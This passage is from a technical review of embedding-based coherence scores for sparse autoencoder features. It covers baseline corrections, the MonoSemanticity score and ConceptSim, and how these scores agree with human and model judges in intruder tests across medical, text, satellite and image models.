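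Embedding libraries usually return a full table of similarities, with a 1 on the diagonal where each context is compared with itself, and it is easy to include the diagonal in the average by mistake. By the identity, the mean of the whole table is $\lVert u \rVert^2$, which exceeds the score by $(1 - C)/k$. In the example, it is 0.60 instead of 0.40. For two contexts with a cosine of 0, it is 0.5 instead of 0. Because the error shrinks as $k$ grows, coherence appears to fall with $k$ when nothing else has changed.

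Averaging the cosines discards information about how the contexts are arranged. If ten contexts form two groups of five, identical within each group and perpendicular between groups, 20 pairs have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of 0, so the score is 0.44. Ten contexts that all have a cosine of 0.44 with each other get the same score. The individual cosines distinguish the two cases, and keeping them requires no extra computation.

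### A worked case: medical coding

Wu and colleagues studied a diagnosis-coding model with 110 million parameters. It is a medical version of RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions. The hospital notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised records. Wu and colleagues trained two autoencoders, each with 6,144 features, on the model's final-layer activations. One used the usual L1 penalty on the sum of the activations. The other used the SPINE penalties, which Subramanian and colleagues had designed for word vectors.

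For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored four other ways of turning a model activation into a list of features. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the main directions of variation, and independent component analysis (ICA) uses directions chosen to be statistically independent. The identity encoder treats each coordinate of the activation as a feature, and the random encoder uses directions with randomly drawn weights. They also scored label attention, the part of the coding model that rates how relevant each token is to each diagnosis code. Label attention is trained on notes that already have codes, so they regard it as the current standard for coherence in this field, though not as an equal competitor.

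They drew each feature's top-k from every token of every test note and averaged the scores over the features:

| Encoder | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 autoencoder | 0.3130 | 0.2981 | 0.2747 |
| SPINE autoencoder | 0.3074 | 0.2872 | 0.2684 |
| Random | 0.2591 | 0.2449 | 0.2358 |
| Identity | 0.2498 | 0.2440 | 0.2384 |
| PCA | 0.2371 | 0.2294 | 0.2218 |
| ICA | 0.2138 | 0.2133 | 0.2095 |
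| Label attention | 0.4185 | 0.4083 | 0.3889 |

The L1 autoencoder scores highest of the unsupervised methods at every $k$, which Wu and colleagues present as evidence of its coherence. But its lead over the random encoder, whose directions are untrained, is small and shrinks as $k$ grows, from 0.054 at $k = 2$ to 0.039 at $k = 10$. Label attention leads the random encoder by 0.153 at $k = 10$, about four times as much. PCA and ICA both score below the random encoder, so scoring higher than they do is weak evidence of coherence.

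A small gap between averages can hide a group of excellent features. If 5% of the L1 features had a score of 1 and the other 95% scored the same as the random encoder, the average would be 0.274, almost exactly the published value. The average could be about the same if every feature were slightly better than random. These dictionaries would be very different for someone looking for features to study, who could tell them apart only by looking at the distribution of scores.

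The averages also depend on which features are included. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wu and colleagues scored only the top 500 features of each encoder. At $k = 10$, label attention reached 0.637, compared with 0.389 when they included every code, and ICA reached 0.280, ahead of SPINE at 0.260. In the later table, ICA comes last. The autoencoders also differed between the two experiments, because the first ones had wrongly trained on the filler tokens that pad short notes. But label attention doesn't involve an autoencoder, so the selection of the top 500 features is the more likely explanation for its drop.

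The computation was quick. Encoding a note takes about 0.04 seconds, and Wu and colleagues estimate that sorting and sampling millions of tokens takes a couple of hours, which they have to do only once.

### Letting the activations decide which contexts count

Two later versions of the score do away with a fixed $k$. One is the weighted average over all images from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which the paper calls the MonoSemanticity score. Its weights come from the feature's activations $a_n$, rescaled as follows:

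$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min_m a_m}{\max_m a_m - \min_m a_m}$$

Suppose that contexts A, B and C from the example have rescaled activations of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying them in pairs gives weights of 0.5 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0.05 for B and C, so the score is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.05} = \frac{0.355}{0.65} \approx 0.55$$

The score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 because the pair with the strongest activations, which carries 77% of the weight, is also the most similar. Benson and colleagues, who followed the released code, confirm that it divides by the sum of the weights, unlike the printed formula.

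A set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs, but the identity for the plain score has a weighted counterpart that avoids comparing them. With $e_n$ for the unit-length embedding of image $n$, the MonoSemanticity score equals

$$\frac{\big\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n e_n \big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n \tilde a_n\big)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}$$

This takes one pass over the images for each feature. For the three contexts, it gives (1.97 − 1.26)/(2.56 − 1.26), which is again 0.55.

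The paper computed the score for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It used ImageNet photographs, with the image model DINOv2 as the outside embedder. In each of five layers, CLIP's highest-scoring neuron scored 0.01. In autoencoders with no more features than the layer had neurons, the highest-scoring feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. In autoencoders 64 times as wide as the layer, the highest score was 1.00 in every layer.

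Part of this contrast probably comes from the weighting. Most sparse features are zero on almost every image, so only a few images have any weight. A neuron usually has some value on every image. Suppose its values follow a bell curve, with extremes four standard deviations either side of the mean. After rescaling, an average image has a weight of 0.5 and the strongest has a weight of 1. Even if the sixteen strongest images all showed koalas, they would barely affect the score, because tens of thousands of other images have about half their weight. The score would be close to the average similarity of all the images. A fairer comparison would use the same number of top images for neurons and features.

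Comparing the best feature of each dictionary also favours wide dictionaries, which have more chances to produce an extreme value. Benson and colleagues warn that maxima are comparable only between dictionaries of equal width. In CLIP's last layer, scores across the whole dictionary improved as width increased to four times the original, then declined, and the widest autoencoder scored below the narrowest. A very rare feature can score 1.00 on little evidence, because if it fires on only two images, its score is the cosine between them.

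*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) uses clustering to decide which contexts count. It studies language models that sort sentences into categories, and its measure, ConceptSim, is meant to avoid both human judges, whose answers are hard to reproduce, and language-model judges, whose answers vary with the prompt. The autoencoders are applied to one token per sentence, the one whose activation the model uses to choose the category, so each feature has a single activation per sentence. For each feature $j$, the paper splits these activations over a held-out test set by value into two clusters, one for sentences that activate the feature and one for the rest. ConceptSim is the coherence score computed over all $N_j$ activating sentences instead of the top-k, with Sentence-BERT as the outside embedder.

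Clustering sets a separate cut for each feature, so $k$ doesn't have to be chosen. If a feature's activations are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5, the cut falls between 0.2 and 4.8, and the top three sentences count. If the activations rise evenly from 0 to 5, there is no natural gap, and a small change in the data can move the cut. Every sentence above the cut has equal weight. In the running example, if the clustering put C with the inactive sentences, ConceptSim would be 0.60. The same three contexts can score 0.40, 0.55 or 0.60, depending on how the calculation uses their activations.

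ConceptSim averages similarity across all the sentences that activate a feature, so a feature that fires on much of the test set scores close to the average for the whole set. Le Bail and colleagues found many such features in ordinary autoencoders and added a training penalty that limits how often each feature fires. The penalty alone probably raises ConceptSim, because it shrinks the sets of sentences being averaged. A feature could also score well by reproducing one of the categories the model already assigns. Comparing this score with the ConceptSim of the categories would show how much coherence the autoencoder adds.

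SentenceSim accompanies ConceptSim and measures the dictionary as a whole. It lists each sentence's most strongly activated features, then computes the average similarity between sentences that share exactly one of these features, exactly two, and so on. If the features represent meaning, similarity should rise with the number of shared features.

### Subtracting a baseline level

A raw score of 0.40 can be high with one embedder and low with another, because unrelated texts do not generally have a cosine of 0. De Schamphelaere and colleagues embedded pairs of texts that belonged to different features. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the average cosine was between 0.04 and 0.07, depending on where the texts came from, so a score of 0.40 is well above the level of unrelated texts. With bge-small-en-v1.5, another common embedder, the average was between 0.45 and 0.49, so the same score is below that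 level.

Scores depend on the texts as well as the embedder. Wu and colleagues also used all-mpnet-base-v2, but their random encoder scored 0.24 at $k = 10$. Their contexts are short and all come from hospital notes, so any two are likely to be more alike than two windows of web text. Random directions may also pick out somewhat similar tokens, since tokens with similar model activations tend to score highly on the same directions. Wu and colleagues don't report the average cosine for randomly chosen tokens, which would distinguish these explanations.

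To correct for the level, De Schamphelaere and colleagues compute what they call specificity. They take the average pairwise cosine among a feature's eight texts, find the median over features, and subtract the average cosine of 20,000 random pairs of texts for different features. Their features come from a dictionary of 131,000 for the language model Qwen3.6-27B:

| Texts for each feature | bge-small-en-v1.5 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
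|---|---|---|
| Strongest windows from the corpus | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Texts from the trained generator | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Texts that Claude Opus 5 wrote after seeing the corpus windows | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Texts from a generator retrained on rare features | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The natural-language autoencoder in the fourth row is a language model that describes activations in words. The third and fourth rows cover smaller sets of features than the other rows.

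Before subtraction, the corpus windows score about 0.66 with bge-small and about 0.40 with all-mpnet. After subtraction, they score higher with all-mpnet. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore compare only rankings between the two embedders, but even the rankings differ in places. The descriptions in the fourth row score below the corpus windows with bge-small and above them with all-mpnet.

Subtraction moves the zero point but leaves the scales unequal, because an embedder with a baseline of 0.47 has only 0.53 left between unrelated and identical texts. One remedy, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not use, is to divide by that remaining distance, as Cohen's kappa does for agreement between judges:

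$$\frac{C - C_0}{1 - C_0}$$

Here $C_0$ is the baseline level. If we set $C_0$ to the middle of each reported range, the corpus windows score 0.36 with both embedders, and the generator's texts score 0.58 and 0.61. The scores for the descriptions still differ, at 0.32 and 0.39, so the adjustment doesn't make the embedders interchangeable.

The source of the contexts also strongly affects the result. The first two rows cover the same features, but the generated texts are far more alike than the corpus windows. The generator had learned to produce the single text that best matches a feature, and it tended to repeat itself. Descriptions that a language model wrote from the generated texts covered 38% of new activating windows, compared with 71% for descriptions written from corpus windows. The generated texts had higher coherence because they missed part of what the features respond to.

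Subtracting the same baseline from every feature's score doesn't change the ranking of features within a dictionary. The baseline matters when a researcher checks whether a score is better than chance, or compares scores across embedders, text collections or dictionaries.

Benson and colleagues found that the similarity of random texts is too low a baseline for comparing dictionaries. They studied AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that turn a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel into a vector. They computed the MonoSemanticity score from images of 3,000 patches of land, using SatCLIP's image encoder as the outside embedder. A feature that is equally active everywhere would score 0.262, the average similarity of all pairs of patches. They call this the uniform level.

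Their second baseline is an autoencoder with a frozen decoder. Its decoder vectors are random and stay fixed while the encoder learns to use them as well as it can. Such an autoencoder produces sparse activations, but nobody has trained its dictionary. The average scores over features were:

| Features | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform level | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Coordinates of the original vector | 0.265 | 0.263 |
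| Autoencoder with frozen random decoder | 0.437 | 0.392 |
| Three types of trained autoencoder | 0.463 to 0.472 | 0.460 to 0.466 |

The trained autoencoders score about 0.2 above the uniform level. The frozen decoder achieves between 83% and 87% of that gain on AlphaEarth and about 65% on Tessera, so most of the gain in coherence comes from making the activations sparse, whatever the directions in the dictionary. This is probably because a feature that fires only on a small region of the model's vector space will usually pick out places that look alike.

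On both models, every trained autoencoder still had a higher average score than all three frozen ones. However, the highest-scoring features did not reliably distinguish the two groups. On AlphaEarth, the best feature scored 0.80 on average with a frozen decoder and 0.81 with an L1 autoencoder. A few features with very high scores are therefore no evidence that the dictionary has learned anything. Benson and colleagues recommend reporting both baselines alongside the score.

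The frozen decoder would also be a harder test for the medical autoencoders than Wu and colleagues' random encoder, which was neither trained nor pushed towards sparsity. If sparsity alone raises coherence on hospital notes, as it does on satellite data, an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder would keep part of the L1 autoencoder's 0.039 lead over the random encoder.

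## How far the score agrees with human and model judges

A dictionary that scores well above a frozen random decoder has learned something that raises coherence, but people may still find its features no easier to understand. To check, a researcher scores a sample of features, has judges rate the same features without seeing the scores, and correlates the scores with the ratings. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it is high whenever features with higher scores also get higher ratings. Both range from −1 to 1.

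Estimating the correlation precisely requires a fairly large sample. With 56 features, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.67. With 400 features, the interval narrows to 0.42 to 0.57.

### Dictionaries and single features

Some studies compare each dictionary's average score with the judges' average success rate on its features, while others compare scores and ratings feature by feature. Agreement at one level doesn't imply agreement at the other. Suppose dictionary A has features with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and judges succeed on them 50%, 40% and 30% of the time. Dictionary B has features with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and success rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. B has the higher average on both measures, so choosing the dictionary with the higher average score would work, but choosing the highest-scoring feature within either dictionary would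 give the one judges succeed on least often.

The Pearson correlation across all six features is 0.54, even though it is −1 within each dictionary. A study that pools features from several layers or autoencoders can therefore report agreement that would not help sort the features of a single dictionary.

Averages over thousands of features contain little random noise, but most studies compare only a few dictionaries. These dictionaries often differ in sparsity, width and training, and any of those differences may affect both the score and the judges' success.

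### The intruder test

Much of the evidence comes from the intruder test, which adapts the planted-word task that Chang and colleagues devised for topic models. For a dictionary feature, it usually goes like this:

1. Take four contexts that activate the feature.
2. Take one foreign context that does not.
3. Shuffle the five and show them to a judge, with no description of the feature.
4. Ask the judge to pick out the foreign context.
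5. Repeat with other contexts or other features, and report the share of correct answers.

Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If a judge recognises the foreign context in a share $p$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$A = p + \frac{1-p}{5}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{A - 0.2}{0.8}$$

An accuracy of 49% therefore corresponds to real recognition in about 36% of trials.

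A single trial gives only a right or wrong answer. One trial on each of thousands of features is enough to estimate a dictionary's average, but rating a single feature takes many trials. Even with 15 trials, the estimated accuracy for a feature that judges solve 65% of the time has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

The choice of foreign context affects how hard it is to identify. For example, a line of computer code among four news reports stands out whatever the feature detects. Marked tokens can also reveal the answer if only the activating contexts have them. Paulo and Belrose therefore mark random tokens in the foreign context, about as many as the tokens they mark in each of the others to show where the feature fires.

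The test measures whether a person can tell activating from non-activating text, which they may be able to do without being able to name a theme. In the medical coding study, Wu and colleagues describe a feature for which both judges found the foreign context but saw no explicit medical theme. The judges chose that context because it was the only one about a specific piece of anatomy.

### Medical notes

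For each trial, Wu and colleagues took a feature's four strongest tokens, each with some surrounding text, and a random token from outside the feature. The human judges were a licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee, who assessed 100 samples for most methods. The model judge was a compressed version of OpenBioLLM, a medical language model with 70 billion parameters, which attempted every feature. The table lists the methods in order of coherence score at $k = 4$:

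| Method | Rank by coherence score | Solved by experts | Solved by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label attention | 1 | not tested | 58% |
| L1 autoencoder | 2 | 49% | 46% |
| SPINE autoencoder | 3 | 56% | 44% |
| Random | 4 | 44% | 39% |
| Identity | 5 | 45% | 39% |
| PCA | 6 | 41% | 29% |
| ICA | 7 | 45% (40 samples) | 37% |

The model's results rank the seven methods in almost the same order as the coherence score, with only PCA and ICA swapped, and the Spearman correlation is about 0.96. This is good evidence that the two measures agree when comparing whole dictionaries. The agreement was weaker in an earlier run with the first set of autoencoders, where GPT-3.5 judged 500 random features per method and chose from four tokens instead of five. The Spearman correlation in that run was 0.68, which is not statistically significant with seven methods.

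The experts solved a larger share of SPINE features than L1 features, by 7 percentage points, although L1 has the higher coherence score. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −7 to 21, so the samples are too small to establish that the experts do better on SPINE. Both experts judged at least some of the same samples, so each percentage may be based on more than 100 answers. Even 200 independent answers per method would give an interval of −3 to 17. Detecting a true difference of this size with reasonable confidence would take about 800 samples per method.

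The model judges' results are also inconclusive. OpenBioLLM solved 2,828 of the 6,144 L1 features and 2,713 of the SPINE features, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two dictionaries were equally good. In the earlier run, GPT-3.5 did better on SPINE, by 42% to 35%, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. L1 had the higher coherence score in both runs. Both the autoencoders and the judge changed between runs, so either change, or chance, may explain the conflicting results.

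The expert results are too imprecise to rank the other methods. Among the five with 100 samples, differences as large as those in the table would occur about a quarter of the time even if all five were equally easy to judge. The Spearman correlation between the experts' results and the coherence scores is 0.61 over six methods, below the roughly 0.89 needed for statistical significance.

Both kinds of judge did far better than guessing on the random encoder, even though its directions are untrained. The tokens that score highest on each direction have enough in common for experts to find the one that doesn't belong 44% of the time. A success rate well above 20% is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything. The model judge clearly distinguished L1 from the random encoder, with a difference of 7 percentage points over thousands of features, but the experts' difference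 of 5 points could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues do not compare each feature's coherence score with the judges' answers for that feature, so their results cannot show whether a feature that scores 0.6 is easier to recognise than one that scores 0.3. The judges also read each token with its surrounding text, while the embedder received only the tokens.

### Single features of a small language model

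Paulo and Belrose tested single features. They trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and selected 56 features, about 14 per layer. They divided each feature's activating contexts into deciles by activation strength. Each trial combined four activating contexts from the same decile with one foreign context that activated other features. All contexts were 32 tokens long. They did the human judging themselves, usually with 10 to 20 trials per feature.

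Human judges found the foreign context 65% of the time on average. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 50 trials per feature, and its accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. Claude tended to score lower than people, so it was not finding patterns that they missed. In a smaller check with 40 features and only three to five trials each, two people's results had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69.

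A capable language model can therefore stand in for a person on this task, but the choice of model matters. Llama 3.1 8b found the foreign context only 27% of the time, and its correlation with human accuracy was 0.64.

That result supports using a language model as judge, but it doesn't validate a score based on cosines. Paulo and Belrose also tested such a score, which they call example embedding scoring. It takes an activating context $q$, a set $P$ of other activating contexts and a set $N$ of non-activating ones, and computes

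$$\Delta_+ = \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in P} \cos\big(E(q), E(c)\big) - \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in N} \cos\big(E(q), E(c)\big)$$

The first term, averaged over many choices of $q$, is the coherence score of the activating contexts. The second term is their average similarity to other text, so subtracting it gives each feature its own baseline. If the activating contexts have an average cosine of 0.40 with each other and 0.10 with other text, $\Delta_+$ is 0.30. Paulo and Belrose calculate the corresponding value for a non-activating context and use the two values to measure how reliably the embeddings separate activating from non-activating text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

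They then compared this score and three others with human accuracy on the same 56 features. Fuzzing and detection, described earlier, both need a written explanation of the feature. The intervals follow from the sample size:

| Score | Pearson correlation with human accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test with a language model | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
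| Detection | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Example embedding scoring | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 |

Suppose someone picks two features at random and predicts that people will find the one with the higher score easier. If scores and accuracies roughly follow bell curves, the cosine score's correlation of 0.48 makes this prediction right about 66% of the time, compared with 82% for the language model's correlation of 0.84. The cosine score can therefore improve a search for clear features, but it will often be wrong about a particular one. Noise in the human results doesn't explain its weak correlation, because the language model reached 0.84 against the same results. Detection did no better than the cosine score, even though it needs a language model and an explanation.

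The coherence score might have a correlation above 0.48, since it uses only the strongest contexts. Example embedding scoring separated activating from non-activating text better in the strong deciles than in the weak ones, so the weaker contexts included in the 0.48 figure may have lowered it. That figure also pools features from four layers, and differences between layers could have raised or lowered it.

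Paulo and Belrose suggest two further reasons for the weak result. Their embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is small, and it probably doesn't use the markings that show where the feature fires. It therefore embeds the context as a whole, whereas a person or language model can focus on the marked words.

Human accuracy also depended on activation strength. It averaged 78% in the strongest deciles and was lower, but still well above chance, in the weakest. For the clearest features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weakest deciles, so their strongest contexts represent the rest fairly well. Accuracy fell more steeply for less clear features, and a score computed from the top-k contexts would not reflect this decline.

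In a variant of the test, all five contexts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. With four contexts from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70b picked out the weak one 51% of the time. With four weak contexts and one strong one, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because the weak contexts have less in common with each other. Paulo and Belrose also used example embedding scoring to tell one decile from another. The values were mostly close to 0.5, and only the strongest decile stood out, with values between 0.64 and 0.70.

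### The evidence behind ConceptSim

Le Bail and colleagues justify using cosine similarity in ConceptSim by citing an earlier study that found a strong correlation with human annotations. That study, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), adapted topic-coherence measures to neurons, dictionary features and other directions in a language model. It reports that its automatic measure of readability correlates highly with human evaluation.

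Their cosine measure compares words. They collect the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly, then remove the surrounding words one at a time and add those whose removal most affects the activation. The measure is the average cosine between the embeddings of these words. A second version uses the words that the model becomes most likely to produce when the feature is strongly active. ConceptSim instead embeds whole sentences, and includes every sentence above an activation cut-off. An influential word is a small part of a sentence, so a measure that agrees with people on lists of words may not agree with them on sentences. Relying on the earlier correlation repeats a practice that Hoyle and colleagues criticised in topic modelling, where researchers applied a validated measure to a new kind of model without checking it again.

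Li and colleagues also examined whether each measure gives consistent results, which it must do to agree with anything else. One check is to compute a measure twice for the same features and correlate the results. They cite 0.9 as the usual minimum for this correlation. If it is only 0.5, half of the variance is random error, and the measure's expected correlation with human ratings cannot exceed √0.5, or about 0.71.

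Another check splits the text into subsets and computes the measure on each. Cronbach's alpha summarises how well the results agree. For two subsets with equal variance and a correlation of $r$ between them, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

Dividing the text collection in half and finding a separate top-k in each half shows how much the coherence score depends on which texts were available. A correlation of 0.6 between the halves gives an alpha of 0.75. This check is more revealing than repeating the calculation on the same contexts, which always gives a perfect correlation because an embedder returns the same vectors for the same text.

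Li and colleagues rejected four measures for low reliability, including simulation scoring with a language model and two older topic-coherence measures based on how often words occur together. Their cosine measure was reliable enough to keep. They caution that coherence may not capture everything that makes a feature understandable, and propose using the cosine measure to filter large numbers of features when human evaluation is impractical.

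### Image features

For images, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found little agreement between a cosine score and a model judge. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three autoencoder types (ordinary L1, TopK and matching pursuit), three image models and three photograph collections. They compared the dictionaries using several common measures, including the MonoSemanticity score.

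Their model judge adapts the simulation test to images. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and an image-captioning model describes each square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and infers what the feature detects. It then predicts the feature's activations on each square of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

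Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and none of them included the MonoSemanticity score or the autointerpretability score. One measure in those pairs is called "coherence", but it compares a dictionary's own vectors with each other. The published averages give a Pearson correlation of about −0.33 between the MonoSemanticity and autointerpretability scores. Treating the 27 dictionaries as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.05, so the data show no positive relationship and don't firmly establish a negative one.

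The two scores consistently rank the types of autoencoder differently. For all nine combinations of image model and set of photographs, the L1 autoencoder has the highest MonoSemanticity score, followed by TopK and then matching pursuit. TopK has the lowest autointerpretability score in all nine, and matching pursuit has the highest in six.

The L1 autoencoders have the highest MonoSemanticity scores and the most features active at a time (about 50%), followed by TopK (20%) and matching pursuit (0.8%). This is suspicious, because sparse features usually do well on a properly weighted average. A feature that selects images no better than chance should score about the average similarity of all the images. With one image model and a collection of bird photographs, the L1 features average 0.106 and the matching-pursuit features 0.015. If 0.106 is close to the chance level, the matching-pursuit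 features would have to select photographs that are less alike than random ones.

A likelier explanation is that the published MonoSemanticity formula has the wrong denominator, which pushes the scores of sparse features towards zero. If Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula, their scores partly measure density, and the missing correlation is weak evidence about cosine similarity. They compare their scores of 0.0004 to 0.106 with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the original paper, and note that they trained on image patches, whereas the original autoencoders used whole images. That difference may also have lowered the scores, but it doesn't explain why the ranking by score follows density.

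Only a small human study supports the autointerpretability score. Sixteen participants described two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations on 20 images. On the 14 images where the feature was active, human and model performance had a correlation of 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). Each data point was an image, so the result shows that people and the model tended to do well or badly on the same images, but not that they would rank features in the same order. The captions can also lose visual detail, which would lower the score of a feature that people would recognise at once.

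### Why the results differ

The studies differ in the range of features they include. A correlation shrinks when the features all have similar scores. If the correlation in a broad sample is $r$ and a narrower sample has only a fraction $u$ of its spread in scores, the expected correlation in the narrower sample is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.7$ and half the spread, $r'$ is 0.44, so a researcher who has already discarded the low-scoring features should expect weaker agreement among those that remain. This formula assumes a linear relationship with the same amount of scatter throughout. Selecting only extreme features strengthens agreement, which is one reason to be cautious about the 92% that Liu and Deng reported for features that passed or failed all their tests.

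Judges also perform different tasks. In an intruder test, they look at examples of what activates the feature. In detection and autointerpretability scoring, a model works from a written explanation, which may be poor. Even with the same features and text, detection and human intruder accuracy have a correlation of only 0.50, which shows how much the task can matter. A cosine score that disagrees with one judge may agree better with another.

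The studies also differ in how much context they gave the embedder. Wu and colleagues gave it only tokens, without the surrounding text, which suits features that detect particular medical terms. Paulo and Belrose gave it 32 tokens, though the feature might fire on only one of them. Features that respond to a whole sentence should suit an embedder better. Le Bail and colleagues studied such features with the same embedder as Paulo and Belrose, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. An intruder test on their features would help show whether the correlation of 0.48 was low because the embedder was small or because it couldn't tell which words activated the feature.

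## Why a feature with a clear theme can score low

The coherence score has a correlation of 0.48 with human accuracy, so many features that people understand easily could still score low. This can happen because cosine similarity compares whole embeddings, and a theme common to every context may account for only a small part of each embedding.

### The theme as a small shared part

Let $t$ be a unit vector that stands for the theme in the outside embedder's space, and write the unit vector of context $a$ as

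$$e_a = \sqrt{r}\; t + \sqrt{1-r}\; p_a$$

The unit vector $p_a$ stands for everything else in the context, such as its subject, names and style. The number $r$ is the theme's share of the squared length. Suppose that the vectors $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are perpendicular to $t$ and to each other. In the inner product of two contexts, every term except the first then vanishes:

$$e_a \cdot e_b = r\,(t \cdot t) = r$$

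Every pair of contexts has a cosine of $r$, so the coherence score is $r$. If $r = 0.05$, the score is 0.05 even though every context has the theme.

The theme is still recoverable from the embeddings. In the mean of the $k$ vectors, the theme keeps its squared length of $r$, while the other parts point in $k$ different directions and shrink to a combined squared length of $(1-r)/k$. The cosine between the mean vector $u$ and the theme direction is therefore

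$$\cos(u, t) = \sqrt{\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

| Coherence score $r$ | One context and the theme | Mean of 10 contexts and the theme | Mean of 100 contexts and the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The expression under the root is Cronbach's alpha for $k$ items, and the formula given earlier is the case $k = 2$. Each context acts as a noisy measurement of the theme, and averaging reduces the noise. The score stays at 0.05 with either 10 contexts or 100, although the larger set gives a much more accurate estimate of the theme. A person reading the contexts can also ignore their differences and look for what recurs, whereas the cosine depends on every component of the embedding.

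Real embeddings also share a component unrelated to the feature, which is why unrelated texts have a positive cosine. If that component makes up a share $b$ of the squared length, the score is $b + r$. Using the baselines that De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured, a theme with a share of 0.05 would score about 0.1 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and about 0.5 with bge-small-en-v1.5. A researcher would have to subtract the average embedding of unrelated text before recovering the theme from such embeddings.

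### Broad themes

A feature scores low when its top contexts share a theme but differ in almost everything else. For example, a hypothetical feature that responds to feelings of togetherness might have top contexts from a wedding speech, a report on a singing football crowd, a soldier's letter and an account of neighbours clearing up after a flood. Each embedding would mostly represent the context's own subject, such as weddings or football, so the similarity between them would be low. A feature that responded only to singing football crowds would score higher, though its theme would be no clearer.

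Wu and colleagues found that feature 264 in their SPINE autoencoder fires on tokens related to food, fluids, gastric emptying and pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). They consider the feature interpretable but report a cosine similarity close to 0, and conclude that the measure is uninformative in such cases.

The theme is less obvious than in the togetherness example, and Wu and colleagues support it partly with an experiment on the model's output. They gave the coding model blank input, set the feature's activation to 50 and recorded which diagnosis codes became more probable. Feature 264 raised the probability of the code for acidosis, an excess of acid in the body. Such a large intervention can change the output even if the feature means nothing. When they did the same with the random encoder, 768 of its directions, apparently all of them, raised at least one code's probability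 by 0.5 or more.

Another test supports the SPINE results. Wu and colleagues took common words, such as "and", that label attention had marked as relevant to a diagnosis code, and checked whether that code was among the ten codes linked to any feature strongly active on the word. When they used the codes that the intervention had raised, they recovered the right code for 89% of the words with SPINE features, compared with 26% with the random encoder. So the intervention does provide information about SPINE features in general, but the interpretation of feature 264 still depends on evidence beyond its list of tokens, and someone who saw only the list might reasonably fail to name a theme.

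Wu and colleagues attribute low scores to the diversity of the text and suggest fine-tuning the embedder for the task. An embedder trained to give similar vectors to notes with the same diagnosis would probably increase $r$ for medical themes. But it would also give high scores to features that only reproduce the diagnosis codes, and it would not improve scores for themes missing from its training pairs.

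### Grammar, format and position

A theme can also have a small share because the embedder hardly represents that kind of property. Training on similarity of meaning gives sentence embedders little reason to preserve grammar or layout. Consider three constructed sentences:

- "The committee was dissolved in 1994."
- "The cakes were eaten before noon."
- "In 1994 the members voted to end the committee."

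A feature for the passive voice would fire on "The cake was eaten by the boy" and "The law was passed by the senate." An embedder trained on meaning should place the first sentence close to "The boy ate the cake" and far from the second. The feature would therefore score low, even though anyone who knew some grammar could describe it exactly.

The same problem would affect a feature that fires on the second item of a numbered list, whether the list is a recipe, a contract or a set of installation instructions. A feature for position in a document can be even harder to detect. If it fires at the start of the tenth paragraph, a 32-token window doesn't show how many paragraphs came before, so neither an embedder nor a person can find the theme.

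A second embedder can help if it represents what the first one misses. A simple vector of punctuation, line-break and digit counts could capture format, and part-of-speech counts could capture grammar. Another general-purpose sentence embedder would be less useful, because it probably misses similar things due to its similar training.

Every additional embedder also gives a feature another chance to score well by accident. If 5% of meaningless features pass the threshold with each of two embedders, and the results are independent, about 10% pass with at least one. The researcher therefore needs a stricter threshold, and a separate baseline for each embedder.

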